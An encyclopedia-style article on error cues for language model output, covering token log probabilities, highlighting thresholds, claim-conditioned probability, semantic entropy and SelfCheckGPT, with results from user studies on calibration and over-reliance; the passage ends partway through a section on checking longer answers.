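# Token probabilities and sampling disagreement as error cues for users of language models

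## The warning signs that fluent answers leave out

An error cue for a language model is a signal that marks an output, or part of one, as likely to be wrong before anyone has checked it. A program can get such a cue from the model itself by reading the probabilities with which the model picked its words, or by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Either result can then be shown on screen, for instance as coloured or underlined words, or as several answers side by side. Such cues are needed because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write correct and incorrect statements in equally fluent prose, so the wording gives readers little help in deciding what to check. The models also usually show only one of the many answers they could have given. In experiments with users, some displays helped people find errors, some had no effect, and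 some made people agree more often with wrong answers.

### Hesitation as evidence

Speakers give cues like this all the time. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) distinguish the message of an utterance from what they call collateral signals, which are about the timing, delays, rephrasings, mistakes and repairs in its delivery. Phrases such as "I mean" and "you know" are often collateral signals. A listener who attends to both the message and these signals learns what the speaker thinks and something about how easily the thought came.

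Smith and Clark (1993) studied how speakers show uncertainty when they answer factual questions, using a method that the psychologist Hart had introduced in 1965. Krahmer and Swerts (2005) used and described the same method in *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech*. An experimenter asks the questions aloud and records the replies. The speaker then goes through the questions again and rates how sure he or she is of recognising each right answer in a multiple-choice test, a rating psychologists call the feeling of knowing. Finally, the speaker takes the test. Smith and Clark found that uncertain speakers used more fillers ("um", "uh"), paused longer, let their voices rise at the end and added hedges such as "I guess" or "I think". When Krahmer and Swerts filmed 20 adults answering 40 questions, they found the fillers, delays and high intonation again,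 along with eyebrow movements and what they call "funny faces". The 21 children, aged seven and eight, showed the same signs more weakly, and judges who watched the recordings estimated the children's uncertainty less accurately than the adults', so the signs are less useful when speakers display them less.

Brennan and Williams (1995) studied listeners in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*. Their first experiment repeated Smith and Clark's study and recorded the speakers' replies. In the second, listeners heard those replies and rated how likely the speaker was to know the answer, a judgement that Brennan and Williams call the feeling of another's knowing. Answers that came after a longer delay, or with rising intonation, got lower ratings. When the speaker gave no answer, a long pause before something like "I can't remember" raised the ratings, presumably because it sounded like a search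 that had nearly succeeded. Natural pauses occur alongside other features of the voice, so for the third experiment Brennan and Williams edited recordings to set the pause at one second or five, and they found the same pattern. An "um" or "uh" in the pause lowered the ratings for answers, and raised them for non-answers, more than silence did.

These experiments establish that listeners infer a speaker's confidence from the delivery, but it is less clear that they can also tell whether the speaker is right. Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, asked 50 people 40 general-knowledge questions and had them think aloud before answering. People who spoke less fluently reported less confidence in their answers afterwards, but disfluency had no relation to whether the answers were right. It was also unrelated to the feeling of knowing,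 which the researchers measured as soon as the question appeared. Hesitation is therefore evidence about whether an answer is right only to the extent that the speaker's confidence is.

Listeners can also notice when a speaker's accounts disagree, though this cue takes longer to collect. If a witness says an accident happened on a Tuesday, and a week later says it happened on a Thursday, the listener can conclude that at least one account is wrong, even without knowing the actual day. Agreement between the two accounts would be weaker evidence that the witness was right, because people, like language models, can be confidently and consistently wrong.

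### From a split probability to a plain sentence

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. These token probabilities add up to one. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. The reader sees only the chosen tokens, not the alternatives at each step or the answers that other draws would have given.

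Suppose someone asks when the bridge in a small town opened, and that a year is a single token. After the words "The bridge opened in", the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.55 and 1937 a probability of 0.45. Depending on which year is sampled, the reader sees "The bridge opened in 1931" or "The bridge opened in 1937", and neither sentence expresses any doubt. If a hundred people ask, about 55 read 1931 and 45 read 1937, and none of them learns that the model gave another year a similar probability. At temperature zero, all hundred read 1931, and nobody sees 1937. A person in a comparable state would probably have mentioned both years and said they weren't certain.

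The information missing from the sentence still exists in the probability of 0.55, which the program had to compute to write the sentence, and in the answers it could have written instead. Two independent draws would disagree about half the time (1 − 0.55² − 0.45² = 0.495), and five draws would all agree only about 7% of the time, so anyone who asked five times would very likely see both dates. Measures such as semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before comparing them, quantify that disagreement.

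The 0.55 is the probability that a particular token comes next, not the chance that the bridge opened in 1931. Like any other forecast, it needs checking against the facts.

### What users believed about the answers

Confidence scores can be checked for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. A system that answers 75 out of 100 questions correctly and labels every answer "75% sure" is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its scores don't help a user find the 25 wrong answers.

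The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a signal rates a random wrong output as more doubtful than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a signal that is well calibrated but discriminates weakly. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would require withholding more than half of the correct ones too. If the same threshold triggered a warning instead, the warning would flag about 23 of the 25 errors in 100 answers, along with at least 38 of the 75 correct answers.

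Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both properties twice in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, once for the models' internal confidence and once for the beliefs of people who read the models' answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, two older models from OpenAI and Google, on multiple-choice questions from a broad academic test, and GPT-4o mini on short-answer trivia. For multiple choice, the model's confidence was the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other three. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

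In the first experiment, 122 people each read the models' ordinary explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the models' confidence. In the second, 179 other people read explanations that the researchers had altered in wording and length. The table gives the results of Steyvers and colleagues. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers within bands of similar confidence. Lower is better for calibration error, and higher is better for AUROC. The "matched wording" columns use data from the second experiment.

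| Model and task | Calibration error: model | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording | AUROC: model | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

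With ordinary explanations, users distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while the models' internal probabilities did so moderately well. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o answered 85% of a large trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the selected questions, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The gap between users and the internal probabilities is harder to explain this way, because a general overestimate doesn't change how users rank the answers.

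Nor did users who thought themselves knowledgeable about a topic do detectably better at spotting the models' errors on it.

The second experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and how long it was. Users' confidence closely followed the wording. Long explanations, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, also made people more confident than short ones of 34 words, which in turn made them more confident than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text raised confidence without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one.

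Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the text sounds so sure. One is that developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. The other is that once the model has written an answer, it generates the explanation as a continuation, which favours words that support the answer. In the bridge example, anything the model adds about the opening ceremony will be conditioned on 1931.

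The "matched wording" figures come from ratings the researchers selected after the experiment, although UC Irvine (2025), announcing the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence. During the experiment, each question appeared about equally often with each style of explanation, whatever the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the researchers then kept a rating of a "not sure" explanation only if the model's confidence was at most 0.65, a "sure" one only if it was above 0.75, and a "somewhat sure" one only if it was in between. They chose these thresholds to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, so a little over half of the gain remains without the tuning.

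Another concern is that the second experiment mixed in short explanations, which lower users' confidence on their own. A third experiment largely addresses this. The researchers had the models rewrite their ordinary explanations in a less or more certain tone, without varying length as a separate factor. With 81 new participants, the same filtering gave AUROCs of 0.678 and 0.689. Still, nobody in any of the experiments used an assistant whose hedges reliably accompanied its errors. People might learn to rely on such hedges more than these participants did, or they might stop noticing them.

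Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement of its answers but not the accuracy of their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants read the model's answer and then chose one themselves. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model had been right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues attribute the unchanged accuracy to participants' lack of independent knowledge. This is plausible because the questions were hard and the participants were not specialists, so even someone who correctly suspected an answer had little basis for choosing a better one. People who can consult a reference work or run a test are in a different position, which the experiments do not cover.

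Researchers distinguish over-reliance, which is following the model when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. In one experiment, users of a search tool over-relied on it when they missed its errors. A warning can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, as would happen with a display that made users suspicious of everything.

A display of doubt must therefore meet two conditions. Its signal must track errors, so that wrong outputs look more doubtful than right ones. People must also use it well, checking or rejecting more of the wrong outputs without throwing out the right ones. Even a good signal can fail the second condition, because users may overlook it, misread it or have no way to act on it. When the signal is poor, following it more closely does more damage.

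## Computing a signal from token probabilities

The error cue that takes the least computation uses the probabilities a model already calculates to generate its answer. A program can save the probability the model gave each token in the answer, then mark the words with low probabilities. Providers usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log probability. This is zero for a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so a probability of 0.5 has a log probability of −0.69 and a probability of 0.1 has a log probability of −2.30.

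### From tokens to marked words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a typical procedure, applied to medical answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The paper's program requests log probabilities together with the answer and drops punctuation and formatting symbols. A model may produce "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", each with its own probability, so the program joins such fragments to give readers one mark per word. It averages the log probabilities of each word's fragments, turns the average back into a probability p and reports 1 − p as the word's uncertainty. It then emphasises the words whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold that readers could adjust.

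When the program joins fragments into a word, how it combines their probabilities can change the result. Suppose a word has three fragments with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives 0.36, the probability that the model writes all three in a row. Averaging the log probabilities gives (−0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223) / 3 = −0.340, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, the geometric mean. If the program marks words with a probability below 0.5, it marks this one only if it multiplies.

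The product shrinks with every token, so a ten-token phrase scores only 0.48 even when each token has a probability of 0.93. The geometric mean corrects for length but can hide a single improbable token. If the first fragment of a surname has a probability of 0.2 and the three fragments that complete it have 0.99 each, the geometric mean is 0.66, while the product is 0.19. This case is realistic because the first fragment often determines the name.

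The evidence on which rule works better comes from research on whole claims. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) had several models write biographies, split the text into short factual claims and tested how well different scores identified the false ones. Two of their baseline scores differ only in the joining rule. One is the product of the probabilities in a claim, and the other, perplexity, is the reciprocal of their geometric mean. Across four models writing in English, the product had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.64, and perplexity was 0.01 to 0.03 lower each time, a difference smaller than the reported margins of error. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) tried four rules on claims from 16 models and also found that the product worked best, whichever score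 they applied it to. A rule that penalises length may rank claims slightly better because longer claims contain more that can be wrong. A tool that applies one fixed threshold to words of all lengths still has the length problem.

### Where to set the threshold

Published tools use quite different thresholds. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, highlighted tokens in code written by OpenAI's Codex if their probability was below 0.694. They wanted to compare these highlights with those of an edit model, which predicts what programmers will change, so they chose a threshold at which both methods marked about the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters). Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, labelled tokens in advice from GPT-4o "uncertain" below a log probability of −1 and "slightly uncertain" below −0.5. They wanted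 to show the doubtful parts without overwhelming the reader.

The table puts these thresholds on one scale, adds an even chance for comparison, and applies them to the two possible years in the bridge example.

| Threshold | Probability | Log probability | Marks "1931" (0.55)? | Marks "1937" (0.45)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 0.694 | −0.37 | Yes | Yes |
| Bo and colleagues, "slightly uncertain" | 0.61 | −0.50 | Yes | Yes |
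| Even chance | 0.50 | −0.69 | No | Yes |
| Bo and colleagues, "uncertain" | 0.37 | −1.00 | No | No |

A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's most probable token, since all the others share less than half. The strictest threshold in the table, 0.694, therefore marks some tokens that are twice as probable as all the others combined. The most lenient, 0.37, leaves the bridge's date unmarked whichever year the reader sees. A tool can show several tiers instead of using a single cut-off. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source auditing tool that sorts tokens into five tiers, with boundaries at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both years for the bridge would fall into the middle tier.

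Neither 0.694 nor the pair of log probabilities was chosen by counting how often the marked words were wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues propose a more defensible method, which is to choose the threshold using a separate set of claims that someone has already checked. The resulting threshold depends on the model, the kind of text and the joining rule, so a threshold from one study is at best a starting point for another tool.

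### Token entropy

Token entropy, unlike the probability of the chosen token, depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens. It is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when the model spreads it evenly. In the bridge example, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an entropy of 0.69, which is very close to the maximum for two options.

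Entropy and token probability can give different signals when there are many alternatives. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when a single alternative has the other 0.5, but 2.65 when fifty alternatives have 0.01 each. The two measures can also differ when sampling draws an unlikely token. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 and 1937 a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever year the program draws. Only the token probability shows a reader who gets 1937 that this year had a one-in-ten chance of being drawn.

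Computing the full entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but many interfaces return only the top few. Dentan and colleagues rescale the top candidates' probabilities to add up to one, then compute the entropy from those. With five candidates, the case with fifty rivals is reduced to one token at 0.5 and four at 0.01 before rescaling, and its entropy drops from 2.65 to 0.37. It now ranks below the two-way split, at 0.69, when it should rank above it. Truncated entropy can detect when a few candidates are close in probability, but it badly understates the uncertainty when probability is spread over many tokens.

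The two measures have performed about equally well. Fadeeva and colleagues tested both on claims from four models. Scoring each claim by its highest token entropy gave AUROCs of 0.60, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.53, and scoring it by the product of its token probabilities gave 0.59, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.54.

### Why improbable words are often correct

Many things besides missing knowledge can lower a token's probability. If four synonyms would fit equally well as the next word, each has a probability of about 0.25, and every threshold in the table would flag whichever one the model generated.

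Dentan and colleagues give an example from an answer about prices. If a model splits its probability between "699" and "499" after "and $1,", the price is uncertain, but a split between "an" and "the" after "$1,699 with" affects only the phrasing. Fadeeva and colleagues add another harmless kind of split, over what to mention next. A model writing a biography may be about to give either the year someone graduated or the subject they studied. It may be able to give both correctly, but the first word of either claim will have a low probability. Only a split over the content of a claim, such as which year or which subject, suggests that the claim could be false.

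Code offers even more freedom, because a programmer can give a new variable almost any name and can often write a function correctly in several ways. Whatever name the model picks therefore tends to have a low probability. In the three programs that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, the highlights tended to fall at the start or end of something, such as a new class, a test, a loop or a returned value. They also fell on comparison signs, words such as "not" and "and", and new variable names. In one program they fell on "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of which were correct, and in another on the comment "# Solution:".

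Some of these false alarms are easy to remove. Bo and colleagues deleted the highlights on articles such as "the" by hand, and a program can do the same with a list of common function words. Fadeeva and colleagues found that ignoring such words raised the AUROC of their method by 0.03 and slightly helped the plain product of token probabilities. But this filter doesn't help with nouns, which may have a low probability either because another noun would do as well or because the claim is doubtful.

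### Why errors can be probable

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the probability highlights missed plain mistakes in the same programs. One program used "end" as a keyword, although Python has no such keyword, wrote "True" and "False" without capitals, and named its function "is_ugly" when the task asked for "isUgly". The highlights did catch a misused function, "fromkeys", in another program. The model probably gave the missed mistakes a high probability because they are common in other code. Other programming languages close a block with "end", and Python programmers usually write function names in lower case with underscores.

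Factual errors can arise in the same way. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that a model may have learned false statements from its training data, and that its probabilities are of limited use for events after that data ends. A stable error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability and repeats when asked again. No threshold on token probability will distinguish it from a fact the model has learned equally well.

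Errors also make later errors look probable, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but the program draws 1937 and the model continues with "two years before the war". The word "two" is wrong, but it is nearly certain given 1937, so a display that marks improbable words would not mark it. The model's uncertainty shows up only in the probabilities for the year.

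This matters most for models that reason before they answer. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes with 1931 and the model then writes "Answer: 1931". The year in that last line may have a probability of 0.99, because it only has to match the conclusion above it. If 55% of the model's possible lines of reasoning lead to 1931 and 45% to 1937, and the last line matches the conclusion 99% of the time, the model's overall probability of answering 1931 is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.549. This is much lower than 0.99 because it includes the uncertainty in the reasoning.

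This follows from how the models generate text, but the size of the effect has to be measured. Villavicencio and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reason step by step for every answer, so their study has no direct answers to compare with. A program that can read the reasoning could look for where the year first appears, although earlier sentences may already have made one year more likely. If the provider hides the reasoning, the program can only repeat the whole process and check whether the conclusion changes.

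### Separating doubt about the claim from doubt about the wording

Several research groups have tried to discount the harmless kinds of hesitation. Fadeeva and colleagues do this with a score called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each word, the program takes the ten most probable alternatives, puts each of them into the claim in place of the original word, and passes both versions to a smaller language model trained to judge whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same claim in other words. One that contradicts it counts as a rival claim, and one that does neither counts as a change of subject and drops out. The score is then

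CCP = (probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives with the same meaning or a contradicting one),

where the original word counts among those with the same meaning.

After "She became a", a model might give "doctor" a probability of 0.30, "physician" 0.20, "nurse" 0.10 and "member" 0.40. The plain probability of "doctor", 0.30, is below every threshold in the table. The CCP calculation groups "physician" with "doctor", counts "nurse" as a rival, and leaves out "member", which would begin a different claim. The result is (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.83, so "doctor" stays unmarked. The bridge's date keeps its score of 0.55 because the only alternative contradicts it. To score a whole claim, the program sets the scores of function words to 1 and multiplies the scores of all the words.

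In the biography test, CCP did better than the plain product for every model. The table shows AUROCs from Fadeeva and colleagues. An automatic checker with access to Wikipedia decided which claims were false in the first four rows, and human annotators decided in the others.

| Model and language | Product of probabilities | CCP |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.60 | 0.66 |
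| Jais 13B, English | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B, English, human labels | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese, human labels | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic, human labels | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian, human labels | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, Arabic, human labels | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The automatic checker agreed with the annotators on only 77% of claims, and this noise in the labels would tend to hide differences between methods. The best score, 0.78, comes from only 100 claims. The gain is consistent, but most of the resulting scores are still modest, and the gain nearly disappeared for GPT-4, the strongest model tested. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute this to how few false claims GPT-4 made.

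Another approach, from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), estimates how much each token matters to the meaning and gives the more relevant tokens a larger share of the total uncertainty. Suppose the three words in "opened in 1931" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.55. If every word counts equally, "opened" contributes 65% of the summed negative log probability and the year only 32%, although alternatives to "opened" such as "was completed" would barely change the meaning. With relevance weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the year's share rises to 79%. Unlike CCP, this method does not check whether the alternatives contradict each other, so a relevant word with several good synonyms can still add a lot of uncertainty.

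Dentan and colleagues provide the newest comparison of these methods and add their own, which replaces the judging model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Their method treats tokens that tend to have the same neighbours, such as "699" and "499", as contradicting each other, because they can stand in for each other in a sentence. It then combines these contradictions with the token probabilities in a single entropy. On 9,359 claims in English, French, German and Spanish, CCP had the best AUROC overall, and the new method came second, ahead of relevance weighting and of plain probability and entropy. For a tool that should rarely interrupt its users, precision at strict thresholds is more relevant than overall AUROC. At thresholds that catch at most a fifth of the errors, 78% of the claims flagged by the new method were wrong on average, compared with 69% for CCP.

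In one of the paper's checks, most of the signal was already in the token probabilities, and information about contradictions added little. Token entropy alone scored 0.452 on a summary of precision across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, and the combined score reached 0.476.

These repairs also take time. Fadeeva and colleagues found that CCP increased running time by 3% to 8%, not counting the step that splits the text into claims. Dentan and colleagues found that the better versions of CCP increased it by 46% on a graphics processor and by up to 369% without one, compared with 5.6% for their own method. The two groups used different hardware and settings, so the added time on a given system is hard to predict from either result.

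*GENUINE* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to learn which words matter. A parser first links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, forming a tree. For each word in the tree, the network receives the probability and entropy and, where the model's internals are accessible, the internal representation. It is trained on answers labelled right or wrong to combine these inputs into one score for the whole answer. Wang and colleagues report AUROCs up to 29% higher than those of methods based on semantic entropy, and calibration errors more than 15% lower. The 29% is the largest relative gain, which would raise an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and gains on short answers were modest.

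Further tests by the researchers leave it unclear how much the method depends on the grammatical tree. For trivia answers from Llama 3 8B, replacing the tree with a simple chain of neighbouring words lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.885, well within the variation between runs, though the tree helped more with another model. The method also depends heavily on clean labels, and the AUROC fell to 0.705 when the researchers corrupted 2% of them. Because the method produces one score per answer, readers can use it to identify a doubtful answer but not the doubtful word within it.

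### Which models return log probabilities

All these methods need access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as a Llama, Gemma or Mistral model, can read the full probability distribution at every step, as well as the internal representations that *GENUINE* can use.

Whether a commercial model returns token probabilities depends on the provider. Lucas and colleagues connect their auditing tool to ten providers, including Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and name OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as returning log probabilities. Their list is by company, but a company may return log probabilities for one model and not another, or change its policy with a new release. A developer has to send a request to the exact model to check.

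Even an interface that provides token probabilities may limit how many it returns. OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token to Fadeeva and colleagues. In their tests, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02, and they suspect that the limit contributed to CCP's weaker result for GPT-3.5.

If a provider doesn't return token probabilities, a developer could run the finished text through an open model and use its probabilities instead. Fadeeva and colleagues criticise this substitute because it measures what a different model would have written, and so gives a biased picture of the original model's uncertainty. Any user can still ask the original model the same question again and compare the answers.

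## Sampling several answers and measuring how far they disagree

Resampling means asking the same model the same question several times and comparing the answers. A program sends each request as a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and sets the temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. It then estimates the sampling disagreement, or how much the answers differ in meaning. Models that reason before they answer also redo the reasoning for each request.

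The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If six out of ten answers date the bridge to 1931, three to 1937 and one to 1929, the share is 0.6. This is easy to compute and explain to a user, but it ignores how the remaining answers divide. The share is 0.6 whether the other four answers all name 1937 or name four different years. The program also needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. If it compared them letter by letter, it would count "1931", "It opened in 1931" and "The opening took place in 1931" as three different answers.

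### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

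The calculation starts with a set of sampled answers, usually about ten. The program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. It attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, because "Paris" makes no claim by itself. The comparison can be done by a small entailment model, like the one CCP uses, or by a general language model with a suitable prompt. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison tests entailment in both directions. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, their entailment model had correctly judged whether answers were equivalent 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

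Next, the program estimates the probability of each group and computes the entropy:

P(c) = Σ P(s), summed over the answers s in group c

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over all groups c

P(s), the probability of a whole answer, is the product of its token probabilities. The program has only the answers it sampled, so it adds up their probabilities within each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. In practice, it often replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities to correct for length.

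A simpler version needs no token probabilities. It estimates each group's probability from counts:

P(c) = (number of answers in group c) / (number of answers sampled).

With ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different wordings of one answer form a single group with a probability of 1, so their entropy is 0. Without grouping, the same ten wordings would score 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Entropy also distinguishes the two cases in which the largest group has the same share of the answers. Groups of 6 and 4 score 0.67, while a group of 6 and four single answers score 1.23.

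Semantic entropy describes the question, not the answer on the screen. In the example it is 0.90 whether the user reads 1931 or 1929, although nine of the ten samples contradict 1929. A tool that displays a randomly sampled answer should therefore also report how many samples agree with it. The problem is smaller if the tool displays an answer generated at a low temperature, because that answer will usually belong to the largest group.

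### Tests on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with ten samples per question. On trivia questions, the largest model's answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the groups. On questions about a supplied paragraph, the AUROC was 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for counting.

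The broadest test comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used six versions of the open models LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023, and five question sets covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school mathematics (SVAMP). For each of 400 test questions per set, each model generated ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1. GPT-4 compared this last answer with a reference answer to decide whether it was right. The table shows the study's AUROCs, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

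| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability of "true" when the model judges its answer next to other samples, after seeing solved examples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | The probabilities of the sampled answers, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state and labelled answers | 0.687 |

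Plain entropy and semantic entropy both start from sampled answers and their probabilities, so comparing them isolates the benefit of grouping. Semantic entropy kept its advantage across model families and sizes, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81, and the version based on counts did about as well. But P(True) improved with model size, so it may trail by less in stronger models.

The researchers made the test questions harder by withholding passages that contain the answers, which datasets such as SQuAD normally provide. With those passages, the models would have made too few mistakes to study. An assistant that can look things up will make fewer errors, and they may be of a different kind.

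Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The AUROCs cover all wrong answers, including errors the model repeats in every sample, which resampling cannot detect.

A smaller study, Cherif's *HalluScan* (2026), had much worse results. It tested 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, sampling five responses per question. Agreement among the claims in the responses had an AUROC of 0.638, and semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Each of the three subject areas had only 50 questions, and the error rate was up to 37 times higher in one area than in another, so the pooled results may partly reflect which area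 a question came from. Even so, a developer who wants to use semantic entropy with a small model should first check that high entropy goes with errors.

### Checking longer answers claim by claim

When answers are long, differences in which facts they mention can also look like uncertainty. Two sampled biographies of the same person may cover different facts, and so differ in meaning, without contradicting each other.

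Farquhar and colleagues therefore test each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. It averages the results over the six questions to get a score for the claim.

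For example, the claim "She graduated in 1962" might lead to the question "When did she graduate?" If the new answers are 1962, 1958 and 1965, the claim gets a high score. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase like "unknown" or "not available", the program assigns the highest possible entropy.

The researchers applied this to 21 short biographies by GPT-4 containing 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. The method had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But when the researchers discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with the other two methods. With only 45 errors, such small differences are uncertain.

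Farquhar and colleagues say the questions are the main source of mistakes, because some miss the obvious point of a claim. The new answers also depend partly on the original text, since the prompt includes the biography up to that point. If the biography has already given a wrong birth year, the model may fit its new answers about later dates to that year. The method also takes a lot of computation. Six questions with three answers each make 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography with seven claims.

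*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares each sentence of an answer with other complete samples, without writing questions. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sample at a time and judges whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If 9 out of 20 samples don't support a sentence, it scores 0.45. Another version uses an entailment model for the same comparison. Another, which needs much less computation, counts words and treats a sentence as doubtful if it contains a word that rarely appears in the other samples.

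Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. For a random signal, this area equals the share of sentences of the type being sought, so the scores are not comparable with AUROCs. All figures are from this study, which used 20 samples for each resampling method.

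| Signal | Finding wrong sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| Least probable token | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| Word counts across samples | 0.856 | 0.585 |
| Entailment model | 0.925 | 0.661 |
| Language model as judge | 0.934 | 0.671 |

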